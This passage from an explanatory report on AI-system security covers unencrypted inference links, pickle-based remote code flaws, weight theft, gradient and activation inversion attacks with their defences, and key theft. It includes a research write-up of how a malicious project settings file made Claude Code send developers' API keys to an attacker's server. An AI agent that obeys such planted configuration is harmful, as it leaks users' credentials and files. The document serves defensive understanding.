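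Engineers left these links unencrypted because encryption takes time and because they assumed that outsiders couldn't reach the network. PyTorch, a software library for training and running models, includes PyTorch Distributed, a set of features that lets many machines work on one model. PyTorch's security policy for version 2.6.0 warns that these features send messages unencrypted and have no authorisation, "for performance reasons". A machine using them accepts connections from anywhere and runs whatever work it receives.

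The links between machines running vLLM are insecure by default, partly because they use PyTorch Distributed, whose features are for internal communication only, according to PyTorch's policy. On a truly private network, it is reasonable to leave the links unprotected for the sake of speed, since the machines exchange data constantly and even a small delay adds up. But one hacked machine on the network, or one port that an administrator opens to the internet by mistake, gives an outsider the same access as the cluster's own machines.

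An open protocol of this kind exposes both the weights and the machines that hold them. If one server uses it to send newly loaded weights to another, an eavesdropper on the network can copy them. An attacker who can connect to the receiving server can send it a program without waiting for a transfer. The server will run the program with the same permissions as the user running PyTorch, so the program can send the weights to the attacker if that user can read them, and change them if that user can.

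Encryption alone would stop only an eavesdropper. The receiving server, like an MCP server that has no login, also needs to check who is connecting, for example by requiring a certificate from each machine.

### ShadowMQ

Several popular programs for running models had a similar flaw. They received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without checking who had sent them, and then decoded the messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving and loading objects. Researchers at the security company Oligo found the flaw first in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and then in programs from NVIDIA, Microsoft and others (Lumelsky, 2025, *ShadowMQ*).

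Pickle is dangerous because its data contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a command to run. A program that decodes a pickle message from an untrusted sender may therefore run the sender's code before checking the contents. Lumelsky writes that an attacker who did this to one server could run code on the cluster, move on to other internal systems, and steal model data or secrets.

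The flaw spread because developers copied code from one another. In SGLang, a popular program for running models, the vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server then borrowed from both. By November 2025, developers had responded in different ways:

| Program | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that contains only data |
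| vLLM | Switched by default to a newer engine without the flaw |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added an HMAC, a check value that only someone with a shared key can compute |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, another data-only format |
| SGLang | Released incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research program | Had not fixed it |

These changes stop strangers from running code, but anyone on the network can still read the messages unless the operator also adds encryption.

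Oligo also found thousands of unencrypted ZeroMQ connection points open to the internet. Lumelsky says that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. But the total is a poor measure of how many AI systems were at risk, because the researchers searched for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends at the start of every connection, and many programs unrelated to AI use ZeroMQ too. Lumelsky demonstrates the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but doesn't report any criminal use of it.

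### Rebuilding a model from bus traffic

Weights can also leak inside a single computer. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, copied complete models by recording the traffic between a processor and a GPU. They considered a company that sells devices with its model inside, such as cameras or self-driving cars. The buyer has the hardware and may want to copy the model to avoid the yearly licence fee.

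The researchers recorded the traffic by attaching a PCIe analyser, a device that engineers use to test hardware, to the connection. Interpreting the traffic was harder. Processing one image produced millions of packets, often out of order, and only 1% to 2% of them were useful. NVIDIA also doesn't publish the format of the commands that its GPUs receive.

To get around this, Zhu and colleagues first ran models whose structure they knew. Each type of layer uses its own small GPU programs, so they could build a database linking the programs in the traffic to the layers. They then ran the target model on a single image, sorted the packets, looked up each program to work out the model's structure, and extracted the weights.

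The method worked on all three models tested, on three different GPUs. Rebuilding a model took 5 to 17 minutes, and each copy was exactly as accurate as the original on 10,000 test images. The copies lacked dropout layers, which models use only during training.

These were small image-recognition models, and a trillion-weight model has over 60,000 times as many weights as the largest of them. Memory was already a limit in 2020, when the analyser could hold 4 GB of traffic in each direction and a 500 MB model produced slightly more than that. Zhu and colleagues pointed to a better analyser with 64 GB of memory, but each of eight GPUs sharing a 1 TB model would receive 125 GB in weights alone. They also suggested avoiding the limit by recording a few layers at a time over repeated runs, but they didn't test this.

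### Encrypted PCIe and NVLink

The first defence Zhu and colleagues suggested was encrypting PCIe traffic, but they noted that ordinary GPUs of the time could not do this. NVIDIA has since added this encryption to its data-centre GPUs as part of a mode that runs the model in a trusted execution environment. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the GPU and the software controlling it protect their traffic much as TLS does, with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, encryption, and checks that expose altered or repeated messages.

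A PCIe analyser like the one used in the Hermes attack would then record only ciphertext. But the operator has to switch this mode on and needs a main processor that supports it.

In servers with eight of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the protected mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not the traffic between GPUs over NVLink. NVIDIA left that traffic unencrypted to improve performance. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt both. To exploit the unencrypted traffic in a Hopper server, an attacker would have to access very fast connections inside the machine, which is much harder than tapping a network cable. NVIDIA doesn't promise protection against "sophisticated physical attacks" on either generation.

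### What the encryption costs

Recent measurements suggest that encryption on these links is fast enough to be practical, though it once looked too slow. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, with the server's protections on and off. Both researchers work at the company Confidential.ai.

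| Workload | Speed lost with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, software adapted for encryption | Under 1% in most tests |
| Four GPUs, long replies | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long replies | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard SGLang software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Encryption itself causes little of the large performance loss seen with standard software. Without protection, the GPU starts on the next token while the previous one is still on its way to the CPU. In the protected mode, the standard version of SGLang makes the GPU wait for each token to arrive. A software patch restores the overlap and removes almost all of the delay. Each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in this mode, which adds up if the software sends many small commands instead of grouping them.

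The paper's headline figure of a 1% to 3% loss for well-configured systems is a little optimistic. With eight GPUs and 64 or more simultaneous requests, the loss was 5.4%. The results also vary from run to run. For one setting with 32 simultaneous requests, single runs showed losses of about 1% and 4.8%, while two sets of five runs showed 2.8% and 3.6%. NVIDIA reports that its GPUs keep up to 98% of their normal speed, which is roughly consistent with these results.

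Encryption slows training more because the GPUs exchange much more data with each other. It reduced NVLink's raw speed by 11% to 18%. For two common ways of sharing data among all the GPUs, the paper reports a 10% loss, but the speeds it lists imply 16% and 13%. Training is also when weights are most likely to cross NVLink, so the slowdown is greatest when encryption is protecting the weights themselves.

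Encryption makes loading the weights several times slower, but a server loads them only when it starts or changes models. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB/s over unencrypted PCIe, and about 10 GB/s and 3.5 GB/s in two encrypted tests. At those speeds, filling the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200 would take about 4 seconds without encryption and 18 to 52 seconds with it.

Speed is therefore a weak reason for a company to leave these links unencrypted when serving customers, though a stronger one during training. The study didn't measure encrypted traffic between servers, which is what PyTorch's warning is about, or test whether the protections keep attackers out.

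### The PCIe flaws of December 2025

NVIDIA's current method usually encrypts data in software before sending it over PCIe. A newer alternative, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), builds encryption into the connection itself and should be faster. In December 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws in the design:

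- An attacker may be able to change the order of encrypted packets without detection, so that the receiver uses old data.
- After a request times out, the receiver may accept the wrong data as the answer to a later one.
- When a device changes keys or passes from one user to another, packets left over from before may still get through.

The attacker needs physical or low-level access to the connection, and none of the flaws lets them decrypt recorded weights. CERT describes the danger as corrupted or outdated data. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) adds that two of the flaws could also expose data to the wrong user, but rates the severity of all three at 1.8 out of 10. CERT lists products from Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA's as not affected.

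Manufacturers can fix the flaws by following the corrected standard, and operators then have to install the updates. Data that software has already encrypted should be safe from these flaws, because it has its own tags and message counts.

### Models on phones and downloaded weights

Encryption in transit can't keep weights secret from the person who receives them. A phone model with three billion weights of half a byte each takes up 1.5 GB and downloads in two minutes at 100 Mbit/s. TLS keeps eavesdroppers from copying it on the way, but the phone's owner then has the file. Even if the company encrypts the file on the phone, a determined owner can look for the key in the app, as NowSecure did with DeepSeek's, or for the weights in memory. The attacker in the Hermes attack also owned the device, though Zhu and colleagues expected that their method would need changes to work on a phone's AI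 chip. A company that must keep its weights secret is safer running the model on its own servers.

Anyone who downloads model weights also needs to know whether they are the ones the developer published. Many people download open models from public websites or from copies hosted by others. A valid TLS certificate shows which website sent the file, but someone may have replaced the file on that website. An altered model could give wrong answers on certain subjects. Some older model files also use Python's pickle format, so a malicious file can run code when the user loads it. Newer formats such as safetensors contain only numbers and labels, which removes that risk but doesn't show who made the file.

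A digital signature lets the recipient check whether a model's weights have changed since they were signed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient's software computes the hashes again and compares them. The check fails if anyone has changed even one weight, whether on the network, on the website or on a USB stick.

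The recipient also has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign an altered model with their own key. The tool can use Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an account, such as an email address, and records it in a public log. The recipient then needs only the developer's account name, but must get it from a source the attacker doesn't control. A list of hashes on the download page is much weaker protection, since someone who can replace the model there can probably replace the hashes too.

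As with signed replies, a valid signature doesn't show that the content is safe, since the developer's own training data may have taught the model harmful behaviour. The software around the model also needs checks. Signed weights would not have prevented an incident RAND mentions, in which attackers put a malicious package on the official Python package site, and some early test versions of PyTorch installed it and leaked sensitive data.

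### Wiretaps, insiders and stolen passwords

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including wiretaps, bribery, stolen passwords, break-ins and copying a model through its answers. It says that capturing weights in transit could be enough on its own to steal them. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible the group of attacks that includes wiretaps is, but largely agreed about how feasible it is to steal passwords or exploit software flaws. They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

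Weights are probably less likely to leak through a tapped link than through an insider or a stolen password, partly because encryption is a well-understood defence against tapping. RAND describes five levels of security. Encrypting weights in transit belongs to the second, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professionals. Protection against insiders starts at the third, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached only the second.

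A wiretapper also has to wait until the weights move, while someone with an employee's access can request them at any time. The storage system then sends the thief the weights over a properly encrypted connection. To stop this, a company has to limit who can request the weights, require a second person's approval, and keep few copies. RAND also recommends that staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

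The known leaks fit this pattern. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably two. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had given them to approved researchers. In 2024, the head of the French company Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required anyone to tap a connection. RAND's real-life examples of eavesdropping involve laser microphones and a flaw in the video-calling service Zoom, and none involves model weights.

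This evidence is more informative about criminals and careless partners than about governments. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An intelligence agency may also have access to cables that a criminal could not reach.

Even for an agency, a wiretap may be more useful for stealing passwords and keys than for stealing weights. An access token is typically at most a few kilobytes long, so it crosses the link in a fraction of a second and is easy to store. If the token gives access to the storage system, the attacker can request the weights as an insider would. An unencrypted internal link can therefore lead to the theft of weights even if the weights never cross it.

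In 2024, RAND thought that no company could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with standard products and practices. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres designed to withstand such an attacker. They would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND says companies could build these centres today with proven technology. But the centres would have limited outside connections, software that operators can't easily change and tight restrictions on who can enter, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response.

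## What gradients and activations reveal

To protect privacy, some systems send gradients or activations in place of the user's data. A hospital can help train a model without handing over its patients' records, and a phone can use a large model in the cloud without sending it the prompt. But researchers have repeatedly recovered text and images from these numbers, sometimes exactly, so someone who decrypts the traffic may still be able to learn private information.

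### Federated learning and split inference

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals or phones, train one model together. A server sends each client the current weights. The client runs the model on a batch of its own examples and computes a gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the model's errors on that batch. It then sends the gradient back to the server. The server averages the gradients from all the clients, updates the model and starts another round. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) mentions medical models and predictive keyboards as uses of federated learning.

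Split inference divides a trained model between machines. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and then passes it through many layers. Each layer passes numbers called activations to the next. The user's device can run the first few layers and send the activations to a server, which runs the rest. Volunteers can also pool their GPUs, with each running a few layers. Splitting the model saves participants the cost of buying enough hardware to run all of it. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* that the open model OPT-175B needs over 350 GB of GPU memory, which few people own.

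Both methods rely on the assumption that gradients and activations are not the data, so intercepting them is harmless. Zhu and colleagues write that people long believed this about gradients, and Słowikowski and Majewski describe the same assumption about activations in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). It still influences new systems. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) defends its design by arguing that the cloud never receives anything with "a direct algebraic relationship to the token vocabulary".

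A gradient can hold more than enough information to encode a short text, because it has one number for every weight that the client trains, often far more numbers than the text has letters. Sending gradients instead of text is still appealing because nobody can read a message in a list of decimals.

### Exact recovery from one layer

The basic building block of a neural network is a linear layer, which computes

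*y* = *Wx* + *b*

where *x* is the input, *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of extra numbers called biases. Let *g* be the gradient of the model's error with respect to the output *y*. Raising the bias *b*ᵢ slightly raises the output *y*ᵢ by the same amount, so the gradient of *b* is just *g*. Raising the weight *W*ᵢⱼ raises *y*ᵢ by *x*ⱼ times as much, so its gradient is *g*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. For a single training example, therefore,

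gradient of *W* = (gradient of *b*) × *x*ᵀ

Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by one number, and the client also sends that number as part of the bias gradient. An eavesdropper who sees a bias gradient of 0.5 and the matching row (1.0, −0.5, 1.5) can divide the row by 0.5 to get *x* = (2, −1, 3), the client's exact input. This works for any row whose bias gradient isn't zero. If the layer is the first in the network, *x* is the private data itself, such as the pixels of a scan.

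Gradients also reveal the example's correct label. When a classifier is trained in the usual way, the gradient for each class's score is the probability the model gave that class, minus 1 if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative gradient. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) used this in *iDLG* to extract the label every time.

Batches make recovery harder. If the client averages the gradients for (2, −1, 3) and (0, 1, 1), and both have a bias gradient of 0.5, the row becomes (0.5, 0, 1). Dividing by 0.5 gives (1, 0, 2), which matches neither example. Recovery is also harder for the many networks that have no biases or start with a different type of layer.

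### Searching for data that fits the gradient

Zhu and colleagues found a more general method in 2019. The attacker starts with random data and a random label, runs them through the same model and computes the gradient they produce. The attacker then adjusts the fake data, step by step, to minimise

‖∇*W*′ − ∇*W*‖²

which measures how far the fake gradient ∇*W*′ is from the real one, ∇*W*. As the gradients get closer, the fake data usually comes to resemble the real data. In one test on the language model BERT, the attack began with meaningless words and, after 30 steps, had almost exactly recovered a sentence inviting submissions to a conference. It also recovered photographs of faces with only small flaws.

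These tests favoured the attacker, because Zhu and colleagues used untrained networks and modified the image network to make its gradients smoother. The attack took more steps on larger batches. Text is particularly hard to recover this way because the attacker has to turn the adjusted numbers back into real words.

*DAGER* (2024) made text easier to attack by using the fact that a model has a limited vocabulary. For a batch of tokens, the weight gradient of a linear layer is

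∇*W* = *X*ᵀ*G*

where each row of *X* is one token's embedding and *G* contains the gradients of the outputs. Every column of ∇*W* is therefore a mixture of the embeddings in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than each embedding has numbers (the model's "width"), these mixtures fill only a small part of the space of possible embeddings. A token from the batch falls inside this part, and any other token almost certainly falls outside it. The attacker tests every token in the vocabulary, then uses the next layer's gradient to put the survivors in order, one word at a time.

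| Attack | Model | Texts in one gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | GPT-2, width 768 | 128 short sentences | 0 to 30 |
| DAGER | Llama-2 7B, width 4,096 | 128 short sentences | 98 to 99.7 |
| DAGER, retested by Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 32 |
| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | The same | 76 |
| TIGER | Gemma-3-4B | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92 |
| TIGER, with noise added | Gemma-3-4B | The same | 19 |

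The scores, out of 100, measure how many of the original words the attack recovered. For film reviews, the words also had to be in the right order. DAGER did much better on the larger model because greater width makes tokens easier to tell apart, so larger models can leak more.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targeted longer texts. Sixteen reviews can contain 8,192 tokens, twice GPT-J's width, which is too many for DAGER's test to work. SOMP instead builds a list of plausible sentences and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed gradient. It recovered some text even from batches of 128 reviews.

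Changing how clients train doesn't reliably prevent recovery either. Clients often take several training steps before they send an update, but DAGER still scored 95 on GPT-2 after ten passes through 16 film-review sentences. Another common approach, LoRA, freezes the model and trains only small added tables, so the client sends far fewer numbers. DAGER scored 94 to 95 with LoRA tables of size 256. But Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that the size is typically between 1 and 64, and that DAGER fails if the batch has more tokens than the table size.

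MineGrad gets around the limit by using a malicious server, which sends clients a model altered so that each token's position strongly affects the gradient. Each column of the LoRA gradient is then a mixture dominated by one token, which the server can recover, and different layers reveal different tokens. The altered model may train badly, but users may not notice, because phones often train at night while they charge.

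It isn't clear how well these attacks would work on deployed systems. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) warns of a gap between controlled demonstrations and realistic conditions. The text results are stronger than the early image ones because they cover trained models and large batches. But a company training a large model in its own data centre may combine millions of tokens in one update, far more than any of these attacks has handled.

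### Recovering prompts from activations

Activations are an easier target than gradients because they usually come from a single user's prompt, not a mix of examples. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a standard language model starts with random weights and undergoes ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts produce the same activations is zero. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, but the researchers compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none with matching activations.

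The same paper also presents SIPIT, an attack for someone who has the weights and one layer's activations for every token. These models read from left to right, so the first token's activations depend only on that token. The attacker tries tokens until one produces the observed numbers, keeps it, and repeats the process for the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt needs at most a million tries, even though there are about 10^94 possible prompts. A shortcut usually finds each token much sooner. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 perfectly, in an average of 28 seconds each.

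The attacker can check the recovered prompt without seeing the original. Słowikowski and Majewski used a slower method that recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. When the method picked a wrong token, the activations stopped matching from that point on, so an attacker could locate the error.

Others have attacked much larger models and longer prompts. Qu and colleagues divided Llama-65B among four machines and gave the attacker the last one, where the activations have passed through the most layers. The attack recovered 88.4% of tokens in a set of airline reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100. This is a single example, but it is evidence against the hope that deeper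 layers make the original text unrecoverable.

A high token recovery rate can hide how few documents are recovered without errors. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) recovered 94.2% of tokens from GPT-2's activations, but only 13.7% of documents without a single error. When the attacker also had the gradients that the server returns during split training, it recovered 97.4% of tokens and 37.8% of documents. The remaining errors may not matter much, since a medical record with a few wrong words is still a serious leak.

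An attacker without the weights can train a separate model to translate activations into text, but must first collect activations for texts similar to the ones they want to recover. Dong and colleagues scored 81.6 with this method on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

The KV cache leaks in the same way, and inference servers often send it to each other over unencrypted links. The cache's entries correspond to individual tokens, and one layer's entries are enough to recover the prompt, according to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026).

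### What TLS prevents

TLS stops an outside eavesdropper from carrying out any of these attacks. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes an attacker who intercepts traffic between client and server and knows the model's weights. The weights are easy to get in federated learning, where the server sends them to every client, but TLS would still keep the attacker from reading the gradient.

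But the federated server has to decrypt a gradient to average it, and the next machine in split inference has to decrypt activations to run its layers. Most of the attacks above assume the attacker is such a recipient, following the protocol correctly and studying what arrives. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) stresses that its attack on split inference uses only what the server legitimately receives. The client can't detect this, because nothing unusual happens on the network.

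So whether the user meant to trust every machine that decrypts the messages, the third premise of the argument from encryption, matters as much here as for plain text. A volunteer who runs the later layers of a model should count as someone who can read the prompt.

### Altered updates

An attacker who can change a gradient can change the shared model. Suppose three clients send changes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for one weight. The server averages them and raises the weight by 0.2. If an attacker replaces the last value with −2.9, the server instead lowers the weight by 0.8, four times as far in the opposite direction. With *N* clients, the attacker can shift the average by any amount *d* by changing one update by *N* × *d*.

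Random changes to gradients would ruin the model, which the operator would probably notice. A careful attacker could instead push the model towards wrong answers on only one subject. The server then sends the altered weights to every client, where the damage persists. An altered activation normally affects only one conversation, but Qu and colleagues note that a participant in split inference could use one to manipulate the generated text.

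TLS detects changes made on the network, but it can't stop a dishonest client from sending a harmful update. A digital signature would show which client sent the update, but not whether the client computed it honestly. The server can limit the damage by capping each update. With a cap of 0.5 in the example, the attacker's value becomes −0.5 and the average is zero, so the attacker can cancel the honest clients' updates but not reverse them. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* cites a re-evaluation in which several well-known attacks of this kind had much less effect under realistic conditions.

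Changes to the model on its way to a client threaten privacy. A man-in-the-middle who could make such changes and read the gradient the client sent back could carry out the same attack as MineGrad's dishonest server.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the total of the clients' updates, which is all it needs, without seeing any single update. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the masked updates.

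Suppose clients A, B and C have updates 4, 7 and 1, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. A and B share the mask 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 35.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 50 + 20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | − 50 + 35 | 92 |
| C | 1 | − 20 − 35 | 46 |

The server adds 74, 92 and 46 to get 212, which is 12 modulo 100, the correct total. It can't learn anything about A's update from 74 alone, because any update could have produced that number with different masks. In practice, clients use a much larger modulus and mask every number in the gradient.

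Clients can agree on their masks through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, usually with the server relaying the messages. A dishonest server could then act as a man-in-the-middle and learn the masks, so clients need a way to verify each other's keys.

The method also has drawbacks. If C's phone loses its connection before sending, the server has only 74 and 92, and the masks that A and B share with C don't cancel. In practical versions, clients exchange backup pieces of their secrets in advance so that the others can remove C's masks. This exchange takes extra messages. If every pair shares a mask, 1,000 clients need 499,500 masks. Because the server can't see individual updates, it can't easily spot or cap a harmful one unless clients also prove that their updates are within limits.

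The total can still leak information. If B and C collude with the server, they can subtract their 7 and 1 from 12 to get A's update. Even without collusion, when each client takes one training step, the total is like the gradient of one larger batch, which is what SOMP attacks. Three clients with 16 texts each produce a batch of 48, well within the range where SOMP recovered some text. Secure aggregation with thousands of clients offers much better protection and also hides whose text it was.

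### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result, including from the total or the finished model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's data. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the person took part could become at most 73% sure of it.

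The software first limits the size of each contribution. With a limit of 1, for example, it shrinks the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). It then adds random noise large enough to hide any contribution of that size and tracks the privacy lost over many rounds.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested noise alone on an image classifier that was normally 76.3% accurate. A small amount lowered its accuracy to 73.3% but didn't stop their attack. Ten times as much noise stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 45.3%.

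The trade-off can be much better when adapting a pretrained model. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) found in *TIGER* that noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.01 barely affected Gemma-3-4B's accuracy. They tested their attack only up to 0.001, where it scored 71 on a single passage and 19 on a batch of eight. An operator could therefore add up to ten times as much noise as they tested with little loss of accuracy. The paper describes its results as the first successful reconstructions in settings defended by differential privacy. But the tests added noise without limiting the size of contributions or tracking the privacy loss, so they don't show that the attack defeats the full method.

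Who adds the noise also matters. If the server adds it after decrypting the gradients, it protects the finished model, but the server has already seen the gradients. If each of 100 clients instead hides its own update from the server by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their total has a standard deviation of 10. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so each client can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives the total a standard deviation of 1. This provides similar protection with a tenth of the noise, provided most clients are honest and add their share.

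Split inference can't use secure aggregation, because the server needs each user's activations to answer that user. Noise is also less effective there. Qu and colleagues' attack still recovered 79.5% of tokens after they added noise with a standard deviation of 1. Dong and colleagues tried four defences, including noise, and none fully prevented recovery without badly damaging the model's answers. *SpliTEE* (2026) keeps part of the computation in a trusted execution environment and adds noise only to what leaves it. Without such a system, activations are safe to send only to machines the user would trust with the prompt.

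## Stolen keys, recorded traffic and later decryption

The fifth premise of the argument from encryption is that no outsider obtains the keys, during an exchange or later. Attackers often obtain API keys without breaking any encryption. Keys used for only one connection are much harder to steal, but an eavesdropper who records the traffic and keeps it may be able to work them out years later.

### What each key unlocks

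A request to a model normally depends on three kinds of key. The API key identifies the customer. The server's long-term key is the private key that matches its certificate, and the server may use it for months to sign handshakes. The client and server derive session keys for one connection and then delete them.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What the thief can't do |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Use the customer's account until the customer cancels the key | Decrypt anyone's traffic |
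| Server's long-term key | Pose as the server, if the thief can also get between it and its clients | Decrypt recorded sessions that have forward secrecy |
| Session keys | Read one connection, and forge messages on it while it is open | Read other connections |

An attacker can use stolen TLS keys to steal API keys. Someone with the session keys for a single API request can read the API key inside it, and someone posing as the server collects the API key of every client that connects.

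The API key is the easiest of the three to steal because it exists in the most places. Developers keep it on their laptops, hand it to routers and sometimes build it into apps. The other keys normally stay in the memory or storage of the two machines that use them.

### A project file that redirected Claude Code

An attacker can also get an API key by making the client send it to the wrong address. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, describe in *Caught in the Hook* how this worked with Claude Code.

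Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside the project it is working on, so that a team can share them. One setting, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, sets the address for all requests to the model. An attacker could put their own server's address there and wait for a developer to download the project. When the developer started Claude Code, it sent several requests to the attacker's server before asking whether they trusted the folder. Each request contained the developer's full API key, and the requests also seemed to include file names and descriptions of recent changes to the code.

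TLS can't prevent this. The attacker can get a genuine certificate for their own address, and Claude Code would find that it matches the address in the settings.

The stolen key gave access to the team's files as well as the developer's allowance. Anthropic lets teams store files in shared workspaces, and any API key belonging to a workspace can work with all its files. The service blocked downloads of files that people had uploaded, but it allowed downloads of files that Claude had created. Donenfeld and Vanunu asked Claude to copy an uploaded file and then downloaded the copy. A thief could use the same method to read all the team's files, and could also delete files or add new ones.

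Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. Claude Code now sends nothing until the user agrees to trust the folder. The Hacker News' *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code* (2026) lists 2.0.65 as the fixed version.

The fix depends on the developer's judgement, and many people click through such questions. Backslash's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) warns that Claude Code still sends the user's sign-in token to whatever address is in the setting, without asking again. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the setting, since companies use it to send traffic through their own gateways. An attacker who can already run programs on the developer's machine could probably steal the token without using the setting.

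A key that works only with a signed proof, as in DPoP, would be a stronger defence, because Anthropic's server would reject a proof made for the attacker's server.

### Two recorded sessions

An eavesdropper may record encrypted conversations with an AI service and later steal the server's long-term key. Whether the stolen key can decrypt the recordings depends on how the client and server agreed on their session keys.

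In the first conversation, the client chose a secret and sent it encrypted under the server's long-term key, using RSA. To illustrate with small numbers, suppose the server's public key is 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. The client picks the secret 8 and sends 8^3 mod 33, which is 17. The eavesdropper records the 17 but can't use it yet. A year later, with the stolen private key, they compute 17^7 mod 33 and get 8. They can then derive the session keys and read the conversation, along with every other conversation they recorded that began this way.

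The second conversation began with a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange, like the earlier example in which the client sent 3, the server sent 19 and both arrived at 21. The server used its long-term key only to sign the exchange. The thief can now sign new exchanges, but the key doesn't help them calculate 21, and both machines have deleted the secret exponents, 5 and 9. This protection of past conversations is called forward secrecy.

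TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key exchange, but TLS 1.2 still allows it. If a server accepts the older version, an eavesdropper may be able to record its traffic and decrypt it later with a stolen private key. Servers also weaken forward secrecy if they reuse their secret exponents for many connections. TLS 1.3's optional early data lacks forward secrecy because the client encrypts it with a key saved from a previous connection.

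Forward secrecy protects against a stolen key but not against better mathematics or faster computers. The recording of the second conversation still contains 3 and 19, and anyone who can work out an exponent from them gets the session keys.

### Which AI traffic is worth keeping

Some eavesdroppers record encrypted traffic hoping to decrypt it later, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA advisory that says adversaries are already doing this.

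A common rule of thumb, Mosca's inequality, says when this should worry the owner of the data:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Here *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years the owner will take to switch to stronger encryption, and *z* is how many years until an attacker can break the current encryption. If a clinic's conversations must stay secret for ten years and the clinic needs two years to switch, the conversations are at risk unless attackers need at least twelve years.

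Much of what people tell chatbots stays sensitive for years. Exposing a diagnosis, an abortion, a confession to a crime or a political opinion can harm someone a decade later, especially if their government has changed. Diplomatic plans and some trade secrets also stay sensitive that long. Agents make recording traffic for later decryption more rewarding, because each request repeats most of the session so far.

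Other traffic loses its value quickly. In ten years, a short-lived access token will be useless, as will an API key that the customer has replaced. A recorded command to a robot will no longer help an attacker control it. Most source code will be out of date, though old code can reveal flaws in programs that are still running. Stolen weights will probably be worth little too, because better models will be available.

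Recording traffic to decrypt later threatens its secrecy but not its integrity. Someone who learns to forge a server's signature in 2036 can't alter a conversation from 2026. This is why engineers have mostly replaced the key exchange first and left certificates for later.

### How large a quantum computer it would take

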